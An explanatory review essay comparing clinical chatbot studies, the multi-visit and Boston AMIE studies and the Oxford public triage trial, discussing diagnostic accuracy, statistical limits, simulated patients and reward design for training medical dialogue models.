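*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), published in *Nature*, describes a later version of AMIE that manages an illness over several visits. It uses one agent to talk with the patient and another to consult clinical guidelines, draft four care plans and combine them into one. According to the paper's supplement, the model behind the talking agent went through SFT on simulated conversations covering one visit or several, then reinforcement learning from human and AI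 feedback. This version therefore learned from rewards, but Liévin and colleagues say that, unlike their own ResidencyRL, no version of AMIE optimizes the whole chain of decisions in a consultation.

Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that the multi-visit study compared AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 scenarios. Overall, AMIE's care plans were no worse than the doctors'. They were more appropriate at the first visit, but the difference disappeared at later visits.

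The supplement also gives a reason for caution about AI feedback. To choose a design for the planning agent, the researchers had Gemini 1.5 Pro compare the agent's plans with reference plans for the same cases. Gemini rated the machine-written plans above the reference plans 75% to 95% of the time on average with every design, including the simplest. The researchers attributed this partly to a known bias of AI judges towards machine-written text, and used the scores only to rank the designs.

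### The AMIE that met patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the Boston study. The version of AMIE it tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, with no medical fine-tuning. Detailed prompts guided it through five phases: making introductions, taking a history, checking its hypotheses, presenting possible diagnoses and answering questions. Between messages, it updated a summary of the patient, lists of likely diagnoses and missing information, and a draft care plan.

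The team used practice conversations with simulated patients, along with advice from clinicians, to improve the prompts. But this AMIE had neither the self-play training of the first version nor the reinforcement learning of the multi-visit one. Halfway through the study, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become too slow, so the results combine two models.

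The AMIE that helps cardiologists assess patients with inherited heart disease in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* is also a Gemini model without medical fine-tuning. The shared name makes differences in training easy to miss, and good results with one AMIE aren't evidence for the training method behind another.

The clinic study can't show that skills learned by reinforcement learning in simulation carry over to patients, because the team added no medical reinforcement learning to Gemini, though Gemini's general training may have included some reinforcement learning. Liévin and colleagues report no test of a ResidencyRL-trained model with real patients and say one is still needed. DoctorAgent-RL was trained on simulated consultations and then tested with real patients, but only 20 of them and without a comparison group.

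### One hundred conversations before an appointment

The study ran from April to November 2025 at a large primary care practice belonging to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Participants were adults who were already patients there, spoke mainly English and had a laptop or desktop computer. They had booked an urgent appointment for a single problem, and clinic staff had decided that they didn't need emergency care. The study excluded people who were pregnant or whose complaint concerned mental health.

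Each patient chatted with AMIE from home up to five days before the appointment. One of seven physicians watched the whole conversation by screen-sharing, with the camera and microphone off. The physician had instructions to stop the conversation if someone might come to harm, if AMIE distressed the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician talked with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The patient's own doctor then received a transcript and summary.

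Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems or departures from the protocol, and five because the system failed. The study excluded the other two because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their chart, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. A simulated patient whose record contains one complaint and one diagnosis gives a policy no practice with such a change of topic. Two more patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for the analysis.

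No physician had to stop a conversation, but three times the physician told or asked the patient something that AMIE should arguably have covered or got right. In one case, the physician corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. In another, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, and in the third, the physician explained when to seek emergency care. The woman with the headache needs this kind of question and warning.

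Those figures come from the preprint. The version published in *The Lancet* in October 2026 instead reports one hallucination and clinical clarifications in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. By either count, some conversations had gaps even though none was stopped for safety, and a physician was there to fill them.

Libnanews' *AMIE* (2026) reports that a doctor rated one conversation somewhat harmful. The doctor thought the patient had become more anxious after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis. A rubric could easily miss this kind of harm. A policy that earns points for a complete list of possible diagnoses is rewarded for including lymphoma, whether or not anyone is there to explain how unlikely it is.

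### What zero in 98 rules out

If a fraction p of conversations contains a serious event, the chance of seeing none in 98 is (1 − p)⁹⁸.

| True rate of serious events | Chance of none in 98 conversations |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 3% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.7% |

The study therefore rules out a true rate of serious events above about 3%, at 95% confidence. Even if one conversation in 100 were dangerous enough to stop, the study would have had a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. At a rate of 3%, the clinic's 1,452 urgent visits during the study would have included about 44 serious events. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a serious event.

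Even the 3% limit applies only to patients like these, with a physician watching. It doesn't apply to emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened them out and AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to send real patients to emergency care remains unstudied.

### How good were the diagnoses?

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's suggestions reviewed the patient's chart and settled on a final diagnosis. It was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases, in the top three in 75% and in the top seven in 90%.

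These figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it was largely the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's list before the appointment. If the list influenced the doctor, AMIE was partly scored against its own suggestions. Its accuracy was slightly higher for these patients than for those with a confirmed diagnosis, although the difference wasn't significant. Two of the three physicians who settled the final diagnoses also judged whether AMIE's lists included those diagnoses.

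Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and care plans with those of the patients' doctors, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had big advantages, since they could examine the patients and read both their records and AMIE's transcript. But the comparison method also helped AMIE. It cut the longer list of diagnoses, usually AMIE's, to the length of the shorter one, which hid any unlikely suggestions further down.

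The raters guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were correct (59% of all cases). The blinding was therefore only partial, although Brodeur and colleagues call it robust.

Google Research describes AMIE's diagnostic accuracy as comparable to that of primary care providers. However, the study compared the rated quality of AMIE's and the providers' lists of possible diagnoses, and checked only AMIE's against the final diagnosis. Finding no significant difference among 98 patients also doesn't show that the two performed equally well.

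In an exploratory analysis, Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract AMIE's list of diagnoses and their probabilities after each turn. AMIE became more certain as the conversation went on, by about the same amount whether its final list was right or wrong. Additional turns improved the list only in the successful conversations. Rewarding questions for reducing the model's own uncertainty would therefore have given the failed conversations about as much reward as the successful ones. Such a reward risks premature closure with real patients too.

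### Patients were harder to please than actors

Patients generally rated AMIE highly for politeness, listening, explaining and putting them at ease. Most would be happy to use it again. But fewer than half thought it seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential.

These ratings are some of the best available evidence on how simulated consultations compare with real ones. Real patients gave AMIE lower ratings than actors had in earlier studies, especially for trust. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect basic limitations of simulated consultations. Physicians who read the transcripts also rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four qualities that both groups assessed, including empathy. A developer who relies on physicians to judge transcripts, as Liévin and colleagues did, could therefore overestimate how highly patients would rate a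 model.

AMIE's advantage over doctors also shrank. It had beaten them at diagnosis and care planning in studies with actors, but not in the clinic. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing actors with real patients, because the model had also changed and the doctors were no longer limited to text chat.

Patients' general attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation and remained higher after the appointment. They filled in the survey after the supervising physician had talked with them, so the improvement could be partly due to the doctor being friendly and answering their questions. Patients also knew that someone was watching, and the study paid them $25, later $50, to take part.

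The patients' doctors returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and had read AMIE's material before 44 of them. They found it helpful in 33 of those cases and thought it might have changed what they did in 25. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said that patients arrived better prepared.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE made appointments better or shorter, or whether a questionnaire would have done as well. It also wasn't independent, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it, many of the authors work for Google, and the physicians who rated AMIE are also authors. The design suits a first test of whether such conversations can take place safely under supervision, which was Brodeur and colleagues' main aim.

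### The Oxford trial

The Oxford trial tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do on their own. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants imagined that the symptoms were their own. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice.

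The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

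The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. The table compares those results with what the models told participants.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while chatting with a participant | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
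| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants using any of the three chatbots named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in at most 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which puts its success rate at a little under half. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

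The last column of the table shows that even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong level of care 44% of the time on average. Better conversations alone therefore wouldn't have solved the problem that matters most for safety. The usual account of this trial, that the chatbots had the knowledge but it was lost in the conversations, is true of naming conditions but incomplete for choosing the level of care.

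### Where the conversations broke down

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario, but mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants then included one in at most 34.5% of their answers. The rate therefore fell by about 26 percentage points before the chatbot gave its suggestions, and by at least 34 more between those suggestions and the participants' answers.

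The first loss is mainly an interviewing problem. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In nine of those, the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. A policy that asked better questions might have brought them out. ProMed, ATPO and ResidencyRL are meant to teach models to ask such questions.

The larger loss is a problem of explanation, which most of those systems aren't trained to solve. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. Rewarding a model for the right diagnosis in a clinical note doesn't address this problem. NoteAid-Chatbot's reward comes closer because it is based on testing the patient.

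Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, the bleed in the headache example, in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Other participants steered the chatbot towards a harmless explanation by asking whether stress could be the cause. One held back information to test whether the chatbot's suggestions were right, which few simulated patients would do.

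### Simulated users failed to predict the results

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, consult one of the three chatbots and answer the same two questions. GPT-4o held ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in total.

The simulated participants named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, much better than real people on both measures. GPT-4o may have given the chatbots more complete information, or used medical knowledge that it was supposed to ignore. The simulated participants also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. If a developer used that choice as a reward, GRPO would provide no training signal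 in most cases.

A simulator that overestimates people's scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. To check this, the researchers fitted a line that predicted the human score for each scenario from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario ten points easier for simulated participants was also ten points easier for people. For the level of care, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not show which scenarios people would find hard.

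The result for level of care is weaker evidence against the simulation than it looks. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, while the human scores were more spread out between those extremes, so the slope would be well below 1 even if the simulation ranked the scenarios perfectly. Each slope is also based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. For example, the slope for naming conditions with Command R+ was −0.01 ± 0.51, which is consistent with a moderate relationship.

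The simulated participants were also basic by current standards. Unlike the patients in PatientSim and ResidencyRL, they weren't prompted to differ in personality, health literacy or honesty. More varied patients might predict human results better, but their developers would have to show this through the same comparison with real people rather than rely on high realism ratings from clinicians.

### People who weren't ill, and models that are now old

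The Oxford trial doesn't measure how often chatbots mislead sick people. Its participants had no symptoms and earned £2.25, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them. A real patient with a terrible headache might read the reply more carefully, or might panic and misread it. She could also answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover.

The trial also ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have replaced all three chatbots it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it's unclear whether people would benefit. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, concludes that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician." The trial supports her conclusion for the chatbots it tested, but it can't show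 whether the same is true of those available in 2026.

A test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, suggests that some of the problem remained in a newer product. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for 960 responses (Medical Economics, *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test*, 2026). The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, sometimes despite identifying the danger signs in its explanation.

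Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) also reports that the chatbot handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly but missed others, including early respiratory failure. Playing down the symptoms made a less urgent recommendation far more likely (odds ratio 11.7). A patient who insists that it's only a headache would be at particular risk.

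This test shows what the chatbot recommends when given a prepared case, which corresponds to the last column of the Oxford table. No members of the public took part, so it doesn't repeat the Oxford trial with a newer model. Results with real users could be worse if they leave out symptoms or misunderstand the answer, or better if the chatbot asks good questions.

### Supervised intake and deciding alone

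The Boston and Oxford results are compatible because the chatbots were used for different purposes. In Boston, clinic staff decided how urgent each case was before AMIE was involved, while in Oxford that decision was the task. AMIE's patients also already had an appointment, so a patient who misunderstood the conversation would still see a doctor within days.

AMIE's prompts made it lead the interview and check its summary with the patient, which may have prevented some of the first kind of loss seen in Oxford. The Boston study doesn't show that AMIE prevented the second. AMIE's 90% success rate counts a case as a success if the correct diagnosis was among up to seven it listed, and a patient alone at home would have to pick the right one. Oxford's participants struggled to choose from an average of just over two. In Boston, the doctor chose, using a physical examination and the patient's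 records.

The two studies also measured different things. If the Oxford researchers had counted a success whenever the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, they would have reported about 69%, twice what the participants achieved. The Boston study scored AMIE's lists and didn't test what patients concluded from them. Its results support trying supervised intake in more clinics, but not giving patients the same chatbot without a clinician.

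Neither study compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, the comparison needed to show whether training on simulated patients helps real ones. The Oxford design would suit a first trial, with one group using the original Gemini 3.5 Flash and another using the ResidencyRL version. With 600 responses per group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 43% in the share of people who name a relevant condition. Its written scenarios could include emergencies, which would be unsafe to leave to an untested chatbot in a clinic. The developers would first have to remove ResidencyRL's penalty for telling the patient the plan, because the patient in this trial would have to act on it.
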